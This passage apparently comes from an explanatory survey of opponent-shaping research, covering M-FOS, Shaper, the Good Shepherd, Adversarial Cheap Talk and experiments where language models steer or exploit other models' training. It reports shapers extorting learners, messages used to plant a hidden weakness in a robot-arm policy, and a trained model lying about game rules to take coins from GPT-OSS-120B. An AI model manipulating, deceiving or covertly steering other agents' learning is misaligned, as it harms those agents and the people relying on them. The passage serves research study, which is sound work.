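M-FOS treats the whole series as a game of its own, the meta-game. One step of the meta-game is a complete episode of the original game, which Lu and colleagues call the inner game. The state of the meta-game consists of the two policies from the last episode. The shaper's action is its policy for the next episode, and its reward is its return from that episode. Training goes as follows:

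1. Both agents start with random policies.
2. They play an episode, and the shaper receives its return as a reward.
3. The learner updates its policy by its own rule.
4. The shaper's meta-policy, a neural network, takes in the state and outputs the shaper's next policy.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of episodes, 100 in the prisoner's dilemma. An outer update then changes the meta-policy to raise the total reward, and the process starts again with a new learner.

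In symbols, the outer update looks for the meta-policy π that maximises the expected value of

Σₜ V¹(φ¹ₜ, φ²ₜ), where φ¹ₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | φ¹ₜ, φ²ₜ) and φ²ₜ₊₁ = f(φ¹ₜ, φ²ₜ).

Here φ¹ₜ and φ²ₜ are the shaper's and the learner's policies in episode t, V¹ is the shaper's return, and f is the learner's rule. LOLA has to differentiate f, but M-FOS only needs a simulator that runs it, so in M-FOS f can be any learning algorithm.

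For the outer update, Lu and colleagues tried Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard policy-gradient method mentioned earlier, and a genetic algorithm, which makes many randomly altered copies of a network and keeps the best. Both are general-purpose methods that contain nothing specific to shaping.

### Why a longer horizon is enough

The two-number game from the previous section shows how ordinary reward maximisation can produce shaping. Player 1 chooses x and gets −x² + 2y, while player 2 chooses y and gets −(y − x)². Suppose player 2 starts with y = 0 and moves y halfway towards x after each episode, as a naive learner with a learning rate of 0.25 would.

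Nothing player 1 does can change y during an episode, so x = 0 is best for any single episode. An agent that maximises its reward one episode at a time stays at 0 and earns nothing. If the two players meet for six episodes and player 1 maximises its total, its best plan is this:

| Episode | x | y | Player 1 gets | Player 1's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.09 | −0.85 |
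| 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.29 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 3.40 |

Raising x by 1 in the first episode raises y by 1/2 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. Player 1 therefore accepts a loss at the start and recovers it later. In the last episode there are no more updates to influence, so x returns to 0.

Player 1 could find this plan without knowing how player 2 learns, by starting from any plan and keeping small changes that raise the total. This works because the total has a single peak. LOLA settled at x = 0.5 against the same learner because it accounted for only the next update. The six-episode plan starts close to 1, player 1's Stackelberg commitment.

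Xie and colleagues' agent LILI came to influence its partners for the same reason, but those partners followed hand-written rules, whereas the other agent in M-FOS actually learns.

### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

The shaper described at the start used M-FOS. It averaged −0.51 to a naive learner's −2.14, on the scale where mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection −2. In the same experiments, LOLA averaged −1.30 to a naive learner's −1.52. Lu and colleagues suspect M-FOS did better because it takes into account returns far in the future.

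The two averages are possible only if the learner cooperated while the shaper defected in 54% to 60% of rounds, and both cooperated in 35% to 40%.

The learner fell below its security level of −2 because it was still cooperating each time the shaper switched from tit-for-tat to defection. The shaper had built up that cooperation by playing tit-for-tat. A player that cooperates with probability p against a defector averages −2 − p, so a learner that has come to cooperate 80% of the time gets −2.8 in the first episode after a switch. The way the learner stores its policy probably makes it slower to stop cooperating. Each probability is a logistic function of a parameter, and this function is nearly flat close to 0 and 1, so the same incentive moves the parameter only about a fifth as far at a cooperation rate of 95% as at 50%.

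M-FOS earned its −0.71 through near-extortion of the learner that best-responded to M-FOS's next policy. If that learner cooperated in every round, it would have averaged −1.58. M-FOS would then have gained 1.29 over mutual defection and the learner 0.42, which is an extortion factor of about 3. M-FOS found this kind of policy by trial and error, after Press and Dyson had derived it with algebra.

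### What the shaper saw and how it was optimised

M-FOS had no model of the learning rule, but in these experiments it could observe the learner's policy, because its state contained all five of the learner's probabilities from the last episode. The simulator also calculated every return exactly, so neither agent faced the noise of sampled play, which made opponents harder to influence in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

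The published scores also combine two sets of results. For each opponent, Lu and colleagues reported whichever outer method did better, and an appendix gives both. M-MAML, in the last row, is a comparison method that learns a good starting policy and then follows its own gradient. The shaper's average comes first:

| Opponent | M-FOS with PPO | M-FOS with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
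| **LOLA** | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| **M-MAML** | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

Neither training method produced all of the headline results. With PPO, M-FOS pushed the naive learner below its security level but did no better against LOLA than mutual cooperation. With the genetic algorithm, it exploited LOLA heavily, but the naive learner scored above its security level. LOLA is therefore exploitable, but a shaper trained on reward may not learn to exploit it. In every pairing, M-FOS scored at most 0.01 less than its opponent.

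### Matching pennies and Chicken

In repeated matching pennies, M-FOS won 0.20 points per round from a naive learner and 0.19 from LOLA. The other algorithms stayed within 0.02 of zero against each other. A player who responds correctly can guarantee an average of at least 0, its security level, so all of M-FOS's winnings came from faults in the other agents' learning. Against a naive learner, LOLA moved gradually towards equal probabilities, which kept it safe but won little. M-FOS cycled through policies, so the learner was always adapting to one that M-FOS had already abandoned.

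In the game of Chicken, a shaper can lose if the other agent commits first. If one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 point and the second loses 1. If neither swerves, both lose 100. After a single update, LOLA usually went straight with high probability. M-FOS started from a random policy, so it could do little except swerve, and it averaged −0.94 while LOLA averaged 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its starting policy as well, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

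### Shaping with a policy that never changes

M-FOS chooses a new policy for every episode, whereas *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trains shapers that keep one policy throughout a learner's run. In the inner loop, a new learner makes 50 gradient updates against this policy. The outer loop then adjusts the policy to raise the shaper's total return over the 50 updates.

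One version of the method differentiates through the whole run, so it needs access to the learner's workings. The other uses evolution strategies. It tries 256 randomly altered copies of the policy, each against its own learner, and moves the policy towards the copies that scored well.

Balaguer and colleagues tested both versions on 12 two-player games with two actions per player, and compared them with simple policies such as tit-for-tat and constant selfishness. The trained policy did clearly better than the best simple policy only in the prisoner's dilemma. In the other 11 it matched the best simple policy, so training gave it no new advantage over learners.

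They also used the method to help learners, in a game where four participants receive unequal endowments and decide how much to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and an agent called the mechanism divides it among them. If the mechanism divides it equally, a participant gets back only 0.4 of each unit contributed, so keeping the money pays better. If it divides the pool in proportion to contributions, each unit returns 1.6. The mechanism's reward is the participants' average payoff.

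The trained mechanism produced higher payoffs over ten rounds than the equal, proportional and random rules. Under the proportional rule, payoff-seeking learners should eventually contribute everything, which is the best outcome for the group. With simulated learners, the trained mechanism could therefore beat the proportional rule only by getting them to contribute sooner.

It also did better than the other rules in an experiment with 236 groups of people, though many participants dropped out, and Balaguer and colleagues removed the 39% of responses that the software had filled in at random. The experiment gives some encouraging evidence that the method can transfer from simulated learners to people, but the participants had every reason to go along with a mechanism that made them better off.

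### Memory within and between episodes

A fixed policy cannot respond to how a learner is changing. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of memory that a shaper could use to respond. History is the record of the current episode, which a player needs to reward or punish recent moves. Context is the record of earlier episodes with the same learner, which shows how the learner's behaviour has changed.

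M-FOS uses two separate networks and takes its context only from the last episode. Khan and colleagues replaced them with a single recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from step to step. Their algorithm, Shaper, keeps this memory from one episode to the next and clears it only when a new learner arrives. It has access to what happens in the game but never to the learner's policy parameters. They trained it with evolution strategies.

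They tested it in versions of the matrix games that the agents play out move by move. The learners used PPO and faced the finished shapers for 100 episodes. The table gives average rewards per round, the shaper's first:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper** | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| **Good Shepherd** | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |
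| **Two naive learners** | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |

Shaper's payoff of −0.1 is well above the Stackelberg ceiling of −0.5, the most any policy can earn against a player that always responds optimally. The learner cooperated in almost every round while Shaper defected. The Good Shepherd's agent gained nothing in matching pennies because a learner can avoid losing on average to any fixed policy in that game by choosing heads or tails at random.

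Khan and colleagues also ran a test similar to the freezing test described at the start. They stopped the learner's updates after two episodes, which had never happened during training. Shaper's average in the prisoner's dilemma fell to −0.8, so most of its advantage had depended on continued learning. Shaper adapted to the change by defecting against learners that had stopped at a cooperative policy and settling into mutual defection with those that had stopped at an uncooperative one. A version without context averaged −1.25 because it kept using its shaping strategy on a player that no longer learned.

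Context matters less when episodes are long. In matching pennies with two rounds per episode, Shaper won 0.5 per round, and a version that lost its memory between episodes won nothing. With 100 rounds per episode, both won 0.5, because each episode was long enough for them to work out the learner's current policy.

The hardest test was a prisoner's dilemma on an 8-by-8 grid. Each agent sees only part of the grid and collects tokens marked "cooperate" or "defect". When one agent hits the other with a beam, the game pays both as if they had played the prisoner's dilemma, and an agent that holds three defect tokens and one cooperate token counts as cooperating with probability 25%. These are the average rewards per episode:

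| | Shaping agent | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper** | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| **M-FOS, evolution strategies** | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| **M-FOS, PPO** | 7.42 | 7.28 |
| **Good Shepherd** | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| **Two naive learners** | 5.56 | 5.56 |

All the shaping agents earned more than naive learners did, but so did the learners they played against. M-FOS with evolution strategies and the Good Shepherd's agent earned much less than their partners. Early in each run, Shaper collected most of the tokens, especially the defect ones, which left the learner mainly with cooperate tokens. The rewards the learner earned from these made it more inclined to collect them later.

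### The Coin Game and its flaw

The Coin Game was the first test of M-FOS against neural-network learners whose parameters it could not access. Its meta-policy took a record of the last episode as input and passed a short list of numbers to the network that chose the moves. Against a PPO learner, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner scored −24.62, while two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. Over the run, the learner became more likely to pick up coins of its own colour, which left the other coins for M-FOS.

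Khan and colleagues later found two problems with the game. The first is that a trained shaper is already skilled when it meets a beginner, so it can take the coins before the beginner reaches them. The beginner then gets too little reward to learn anything. The shaper has prevented learning rather than directed it, but the scores look like those of successful shaping.

Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by showing each agent the grid from its own position. They then checked that beginners could learn to collect coins alongside a skilled player, and they recommend such a check for any test of shaping.

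The second problem is that the positions of agents and coins often reveal what an agent has just done. For example, if both agents and a coin are on the same square, they almost certainly went for the same coin and a new one appeared under them, so one of them was taking the other's colour. An agent can therefore retaliate without remembering anything. The Good Shepherd's agent, which has no memory, scored 5.44 per episode and its learner −4.17, while Shaper scored 4.63 and its learner −3.35. Success in this game is therefore weak evidence that a shaper can follow a learner's development.

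The first problem probably does not explain all of M-FOS's result. If both colours were equally common and an agent took every coin, it would gain 2 points from each pair of coins and the learner would lose 2, so their scores would add up to zero. The scores of M-FOS and its learner add up to 19.64, so at least one of them favoured coins of its own colour. That fits the change in the learner's behaviour. But Lu and colleagues did not report a check like Khan and colleagues', so the share of the result due to shaping is unknown.

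### Shaping a learner with messages alone

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes nearly all of the shaper's means of influence. The learner practises a task alone, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and the shaper can only add a few numbers to what the learner observes. These numbers don't affect the task or the rewards. A rule determines them from the current situation alone and stays fixed for the learner's entire training. After each full training run, evolution strategies adjust the rule.

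The paper proves that a learner cannot be steered this way if it stores a separate entry for every situation. Each situation always comes with the same message, so the message only relabels the entry. A neural network can be steered because learning from one input also changes its behaviour on similar inputs.

Shapers rewarded for the learner's failures made PPO learners do much worse on four tasks. On the pole task, they apparently did this by making what the learner learned from the start of an episode conflict with what it learned from the end. Shapers rewarded for the learner's success sped up learning. A learner guaranteed to reach the best policy will still reach it despite a harmful shaper, though perhaps much later.

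The shaper in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* could not adapt during the learner's training run, but it did more damage than a rival method that could, because the shaper's own training had taken account of the whole run. The rival method updated its messages during the run and could adapt to the learner's current policy, but the learner eventually ignored those messages.

In another experiment, the shaper used its messages during training to create a hidden weakness, then exploited it afterwards. A simulated robot arm learned to reach for a blue target. After training, new messages made it reach for a point the shaper chose, almost as accurately as an agent trained to do so directly.

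### The cost of practice

Training over whole learning runs requires a great many of them. With evolution strategies, the Good Shepherd's 10,000 outer updates used 256 learners each, or 2.56 million complete learning runs for a single game. On the pole task, *Adversarial Cheap Talk* used about 8.4 million learners, which took two hours on four graphics processors because the learners were small and the simulations fast. But nobody can restart a company's or a person's learning millions of times, so a shaper meant for them would have to practise on simulated substitutes.

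Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, studied a simplified M-FOS that keeps a table with an entry for every state and action of the meta-game. They proved an upper bound on the number of steps in which its play can fall noticeably short of the best possible. The bound grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the inner game, and with the number of agents.

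In matching pennies, for example, each round has 4 possible combinations of moves, so a shaper that remembers the last h rounds distinguishes 4^h histories. The bound grows with the square of that number, so each extra round of memory multiplies it by 16. Experiments with memories of two, three and four rounds roughly matched this growth. A version that used policies as its state, as M-FOS did in the prisoner's dilemma, needed a table too large for the computer's memory even in this small game.

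An upper bound does not prove that so many resources are necessary. M-FOS and Shaper use neural networks, which can generalise from one state to similar ones. They also need only a profitable policy, a caveat that applies to the hardness theorem for Hedge as well.

More players make shaping harder in practice too. In *Leading the Pack* (2023), Souly, Willi and colleagues put one Shaper agent among two to four naive learners in versions of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The Shaper exploited its partners in all four games when there were three players, but had mixed success with four or five. It had particular difficulty in games that reward cooperation only if a majority cooperates.

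The decline is probably because the shaper has only one action for the whole group. In Souly and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 points for every other player that cooperates, and 1 point for defecting. The shaper can make a single learner cooperate by withholding the 2 points whenever that learner defects. With four learners, it cannot punish one without also withholding 2 points from each of the other three, so each learner's reward depends less on its own behaviour.

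### Shaping unfamiliar learners

A shaper that has practised on one kind of learner may misjudge another. In the game with two numbers, the six-episode plan earned 3.40 against a learner that moved y halfway towards x after each episode. Against a learner that moved only a tenth of the way, the same plan would lose 1.10, because y would rise too slowly to make up for the early losses, and leaving x at 0 would be better. A shaper with context could notice the slow response after an episode or two and abandon the plan, but only if its training had included slow learners.

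The experiments mainly support transfer to learners of the same kind. M-FOS, Shaper and the Good Shepherd's agent all faced learners with new random starting policies. The shapers in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* succeeded against newly initialised networks, and those in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) succeeded against language models whose initial level of cooperation varied. In all of these cases, the learning algorithm was the same in training and testing.

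M-FOS beat several algorithms, but it trained separately against each one, so these wins do not show whether what it learned against one would work against another. It scored −0.73 against LOLA, for example, after training against LOLA. Lu and colleagues did not test whether a shaper trained against naive learners would also beat LOLA.

Khan and colleagues also let the learners keep adapting until rewards settled, which took 5,000 episodes in the Coin Game. Shaper still scored 5.21 and its learner −4.84, so the learner was still being exploited despite the extra time. In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended slightly ahead of Shaper, with 22.40 to 21.94.

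They also had shapers play each other after training only against naive learners. In the grid game, Shaper earned 7.32 against M-FOS, about a third of what it had earned against naive learners, and M-FOS earned 5.08. Neither agent updated its parameters during these matches, although both could adapt through memory. The drop suggests that Shaper's strategy was suited to the learners it had trained against.

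M-FOS and Shaper need new training for every game. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a method designed to transfer between games. DUOS learns an update rule that can train a new policy in any game with two players and two actions. After each match, a network takes in the agent's own payoffs and a record of the moves, then calculates how much to raise or lower the probability of each action in each situation. The agent never sees the other player's policy, rewards or learning rule.

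Lee and colleagues first trained DUOS against copies of itself, naive learners and players that nearly always took the same action. They then added opponents they had trained specifically to exploit the current rule, and repeated this six times. In tournaments against established shaping algorithms that it had not trained against, the finished rule had the highest average score across the games. They also applied the rule learned in the prisoner's dilemma to Chicken and the stag hunt without retraining it.

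This is a harder test of transfer than earlier shapers faced, but a high average does not show that DUOS steered each opponent. Its training also did not rely on self-interest alone. When DUOS played a copy of itself, Lee and colleagues gave each copy the average of their two returns, which directly rewards cooperation.

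## Language models steered during training

M-FOS and Shaper used small networks trained from scratch. A language model starts with habits learned from text, and its developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi used a method called ShapeLLM to test whether one language model could steer another's training just by playing against it.

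### Two copies of one model

Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so each copy can learn separately. The prompt lists the payoffs, gives a letter for each action and includes an instruction to reply with one of the two letters. The model replies with a single token, the unit of text it produces, without reasoning first. Any other reply incurs a penalty, and the round is left out of the record of play.

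The opponent is a naive learner. Its prompt mentions only the previous round, so there are only five possible prompts, and its policy consists of five probabilities, like that of tit-for-tat. The shaper's prompt also contains a count of how often each outcome has occurred. This count carries over between episodes, so the shaper can use it to track roughly how the opponent's behaviour has changed.

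A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds each. After each episode, PPO updates the opponent to raise its return from that episode. PPO also trains the shaper, but updates it only at the end of each trial and, as in M-FOS, aims to raise its total return over all the episodes.

### Results against naive learners

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. In Chicken, both players get 2 if they both swerve and −5 if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. After training, each pair played 100 more games, with these average payoffs per round:

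| | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent | Opponent's security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma scores are possible only if the shaper defected and the opponent cooperated in about 97% of rounds. The shaper earned more than the repeated game's Stackelberg value, which is 11/3 (about 3.67) for these payoffs, so its opponent cannot have been responding optimally.

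During training, the shaper at first cooperated often in this game, then cut its cooperation sharply. It next held its cooperation steady, which kept the opponent cooperating. Finally, it slowly reduced its cooperation further until it was defecting almost all the time.

### Opponents that stopped learning from their losses

In Chicken, the opponent learned correctly. Once the shaper was going straight, swerving was the opponent's best reply and earned it a payoff of 1, its security level. The shaper gained by committing first, which would also work against a flawless learner.

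The other two games exposed a fault. The prisoner's dilemma opponent earned 0.10 per round, when it would have earned at least 1 by always defecting. A no-regret learner can score badly for a while, but no opponent can keep it that far below its security level over a long game.

In matching pennies, the shaper matched its opponent's coin in more than 99% of rounds, so the opponent's moves must have been almost entirely predictable. Matched heads and matched tails were about equally common, so the opponent wasn't showing the same side every time.

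A likely reason for the prisoner's dilemma result is that the opponent almost stopped trying defection. Each of its updates used 100 rounds, 20 from each of five parallel games, so if it cooperated 99% of the time, an update would include only about one defection to learn from. Segura and colleagues saw a similar stall when they listed the actions in reverse order, which made both models start by choosing the same action 99% of the time. In some runs, the policies then did not change until the researchers added a bonus for trying both actions.

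The training also penalised each model for departing from its original behaviour. That penalty can't fully explain the opponent's cooperation, because pairs of naive learners learned to defect under the same penalty.

### What the controls rule out

Segura and colleagues checked whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed learner averaged 2.60 and the other 1.38, but the models' starting habits already favoured that result. When they changed the other player's action letters, which changed its starting habits, the better-informed learner got 1.00 and the other 3.00. A shaper earned 2.99 against an opponent with those letters, so extra information within an episode does not explain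 its success.

Changing the letters also gave opponents different starting policies. From 325 pairs of capital letters, Segura and colleagues picked pairs that made the untrained model choose a given action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against these opponents, which earned between 0.01 and 0.07. The shapers cooperated for longer when the opponent defected more often at the start.

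The starting probabilities allow a rough version of the freezing test. Against the least cooperative opponent's starting policy, the best reply was constant defection, which would have earned about 2.5 per round. The shaper earned 3.98, so the opponent's training must have made it more exploitable. The other two opponents are less informative because a constant defector would have earned about 3.6 against them even without any training, since the original model usually keeps cooperating after the other player defects.

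Differences in learning speed complicate the comparison with naive learners. In the main prisoner's dilemma and Chicken experiments, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of its opponent's, and it updated only a fifth as often. Hilbe and colleagues' work on coevolving species suggests that slow adaptation can be an advantage. In Chicken, suppose one player initially goes straight 40% of the time and hardly changes. The other player then averages 1.6 by swerving and −0.2 by going straight, so it learns to swerve. The slow player can then learn to go straight without planning to influence its opponent.

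To rule this out, an experimenter could give a naive learner the shaper's learning rate and update schedule while still training it on one episode at a time. The better-informed learner in the control used the ordinary settings, so the control does not rule this out. Slow learning is a less plausible explanation in the prisoner's dilemma, where a fast learner would normally exploit a slow cooperator. In matching pennies, the shaper had the higher learning rate, and Segura and colleagues had to slow the naive learners down because they otherwise settled into always showing the same side.

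### Would a finished shaper succeed with a new learner?

M-FOS meets a new learner at the start of every trial, and Khan and colleagues tested finished Shaper agents against new learners. Segura and colleagues describe no such reset, and the same opponent apparently continued from trial to trial. The final games paired each shaper with the opponent it had trained alongside. They trained a separate shaper for each starting policy, often with different settings. The results show that the training method works against several opponents, but not that a finished shaper would work against a new one.

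This limits what the three phases can show. They happened over the whole training run, while the shaper's own weights were changing. By the end, the shaper defected almost constantly. If it did the same against a new learner from the first round, the learner would earn more by defecting and would probably learn to do so, leaving both players with about 1 per round. The shaper might instead use its counts to recognise a new partner and cooperate at first, but the final games couldn't show whether it would.

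Some evidence suggests the counts mattered. According to an online summary of the version of *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, shaping in the prisoner's dilemma failed when the researchers removed the record of earlier episodes. The summary also mentions successful tests with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a smaller model from Meta. Even so, a direct test would require freezing the finished shaper's weights, pairing it with a fresh copy of the opponent and letting only the opponent learn.

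### Steering towards cooperation

The same method can help both players. In the stag hunt, players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Two naive learners averaged 1.30 each, because both ended up hunting hare in nine out of ten runs. When one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. The shaper did not need to value its partner's payoff, because the best outcome for one player is also the best for the other.

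In the prisoner's dilemma, Segura and colleagues got cooperation by raising the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and leaving the opponent's payoffs unchanged. The opponent then averaged 2.86, compared with 1.00 in the baseline.

They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but found that this favours an outcome in which the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. Cooperating raises the sum by 2 whatever the opponent does. But the sum is 4 when only the shaper cooperates and 6 when both do, so a shaper that could teach its opponent to cooperate would do better to withhold cooperation until the opponent cooperated.

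### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, wanted agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit. They first trained several models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a naive method, in which each agent learned to raise its own reward while playing against the current version of itself. Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games tested, including those that had started out fairly cooperative.

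Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, Duque and colleagues' algorithm for building reciprocity, to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters. The original algorithm used a separate network to estimate how good a situation was, but such estimates tend to be unreliable with language models. Piche and colleagues instead ran groups of complete games with the same random events and compared each game's return with the average of the others in its group. They also made the agent play half its games against older versions of itself.

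Their most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, uses free text. In each round, the players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each sends the other a message, then both state how many coins they want. If their claims total more than ten, they share the coins in proportion to those claims. Both do best over time if they reveal their hands honestly and let the player with the higher value take everything, which gives each an average of 50 per round. If both always claim everything, each averages 27.5.

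The average payoffs per round were as follows. The "cooperative" agents were trained to maximise the two players' combined reward:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative with cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
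| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents mostly cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy agents. They also took some advantage of the cooperative agents, whereas the small networks in Duque and colleagues' Coin Game did not exploit a partner that always cooperated. The results varied between runs, and two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed text.

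The strength of the shaping term also needed careful tuning. The agents became greedy if the term was too weak, and did so in all three games when it was removed. If it was too strong, they could increase its value by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

### A finished agent facing a new learner

Piche and colleagues also ran a test that ShapeLLM lacked. They froze a trained Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent against it with the naive method. The frozen agent retaliated against greed, so cooperation earned more reward and the new agent learned to cooperate. They repeated this with all eight of their Advantage Alignment agents.

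This is good evidence that a language model with a fixed policy can guide another's training, much as Press and Dyson's fixed extorter guided a player that adjusted its strategy to raise its own payoff. The new learner benefited from complying, so the result doesn't show a fault in how it learned. The frozen agent didn't need to track the learner's progress or plan around its updates. It learned to reciprocate through an algorithm built for that purpose, which had access to the other agent's advantages throughout training, but it no longer needed them once training was finished.

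The same learner exploited two more capable models when their weights were frozen. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, it sometimes lied about the rules. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B, running at its lowest reasoning setting, accepted this. In the example Piche and colleagues published, it reasoned about arithmetic and did not consider that the other player might be lying. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, accepted similar claims in a single training run.

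These two results show that a learner can find weaknesses in a fixed opponent, the least demanding of the abilities described at the start. The opponents, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano, were never updated, so the experiments could not test whether a learner can steer another agent's learning.

### Larger models and free text

Later work has also trained models to play strategically, though not always by shaping. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a model with 30 billion parameters learned to bargain in free text and earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. It also did well against stronger negotiators that it had not faced in training. An agent can get these results by persuading its counterpart within one conversation, so they are not evidence that it can influence what the counterpart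 learns from the deal.

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method closer to LOLA, called Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO). FoPO adds a shaping term like LOLA's to a standard update such as PPO's, using an approximation that is practical to compute for a large network. Models trained with FoPO in two language games, one cooperative and one competitive, became better at strategic reasoning and improved on games outside their training. However, the models trained by self-play, and their better reasoning does not establish that one model can steer another that learns by a different method.

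None of these experiments tested whether an agent could steer a frontier model while that model's weights were being updated. Segura and colleagues, like Piche and colleagues, steered models with at most about 7 billion parameters. Segura and colleagues leave open whether smaller models are easier to steer and whether larger ones would be better at steering.

If ShapeLLM's opponent had been able to reason in writing before choosing, it might have noticed that defecting guaranteed a payoff of 1 per round and tried it, which would have given its training a better action to reinforce. But a shaper that can write messages could persuade its opponent not to defect. GPT-OSS-120B accepted a false rule, which suggests that the ability to reason offers a model little protection if it doesn't question what the other player says.

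## What happens when both sides steer

Most of the experiments so far paired a shaper with an agent that did not try to shape it in return. When two shapers meet, they can both do very badly or both do very well, and Lu and colleagues found an example of each.

Two LOLA agents did badly in Chicken, where each player loses 100 points in a crash. They averaged −85.96 points, while two naive learners averaged about 0. The two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, so the LOLA agents must have crashed in about 86% of rounds. Each LOLA agent treated the other as a naive learner that would learn to swerve, so both kept going straight.

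In the prisoner's dilemma, two M-FOS agents averaged a reward of −1.01, almost the −1 of full cooperation, and their final policies mostly resembled tit-for-tat. To get this result, Lu and colleagues used a training schedule in which every partner was a naive learner at first. The chance of meeting one then fell slowly to zero, so by the end the shapers trained only against each other. Without such a schedule, the result of two shapers learning independently depends heavily on where they start.

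M-FOS pairs also avoided crashes in Chicken, averaging −0.01, so steering on both sides need not be disastrous, even in that game. LOLA's crashes probably came from its built-in assumption about the other player.

### Why two extorters can end up cooperating

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explained why it helps to train shapers against naive learners first. A shaper that trains against naive learners learns to extort them. If two extorters then train against each other, each gains by cooperating more, so both become cooperative. Training in a group that contains both naive learners and shapers applies both pressures at once, so there is no need to switch opponents partway through.

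A short calculation shows why the second step works. Meulemans and colleagues' payoffs are 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. These are Lu and colleagues' payoffs with 2 added to each. In both versions, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other does.

In this game, a player can enforce an extortion factor of 3 by cooperating with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates, and never after the other player defects. Against a player that always cooperates, the extorting player averages 2 − 5/7 = 9/7, and the other player averages 2 × 5/7 − 1 = 3/7.

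If both players follow this rule, cooperation soon dies out and both end up with about 0. But a player that adds one act of cooperation loses 1 point and gets 2 points back in the next round with probability 5/7, or about 1.43 on average. So both gain by cooperating more, and an ordinary gradient step moves them in that direction. The same is true for any extortion factor, because an extorter always leaves its partner some gain from cooperating.

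The calculation also shows why two shapers may need naive learners around them. Cooperating with a player that always defects loses 1 point and gains nothing in return, so two shapers that start from constant defection have no reason to change. At the other extreme, if one player comes to cooperate unconditionally, the other gains by defecting. A shaper that also meets naive learners has a reason to avoid both extremes, because it earns more from those learners if its cooperation depends on theirs.

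### Evidence for the three steps

Meulemans and colleagues first tested this account using policies defined by five probabilities, with returns calculated exactly. Shapers trained only against naive learners learned to extort them, even when the shapers started out always defecting. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. Shapers also learned to cooperate with each other in groups that included naive learners, while groups of only shapers remained in mutual defection.

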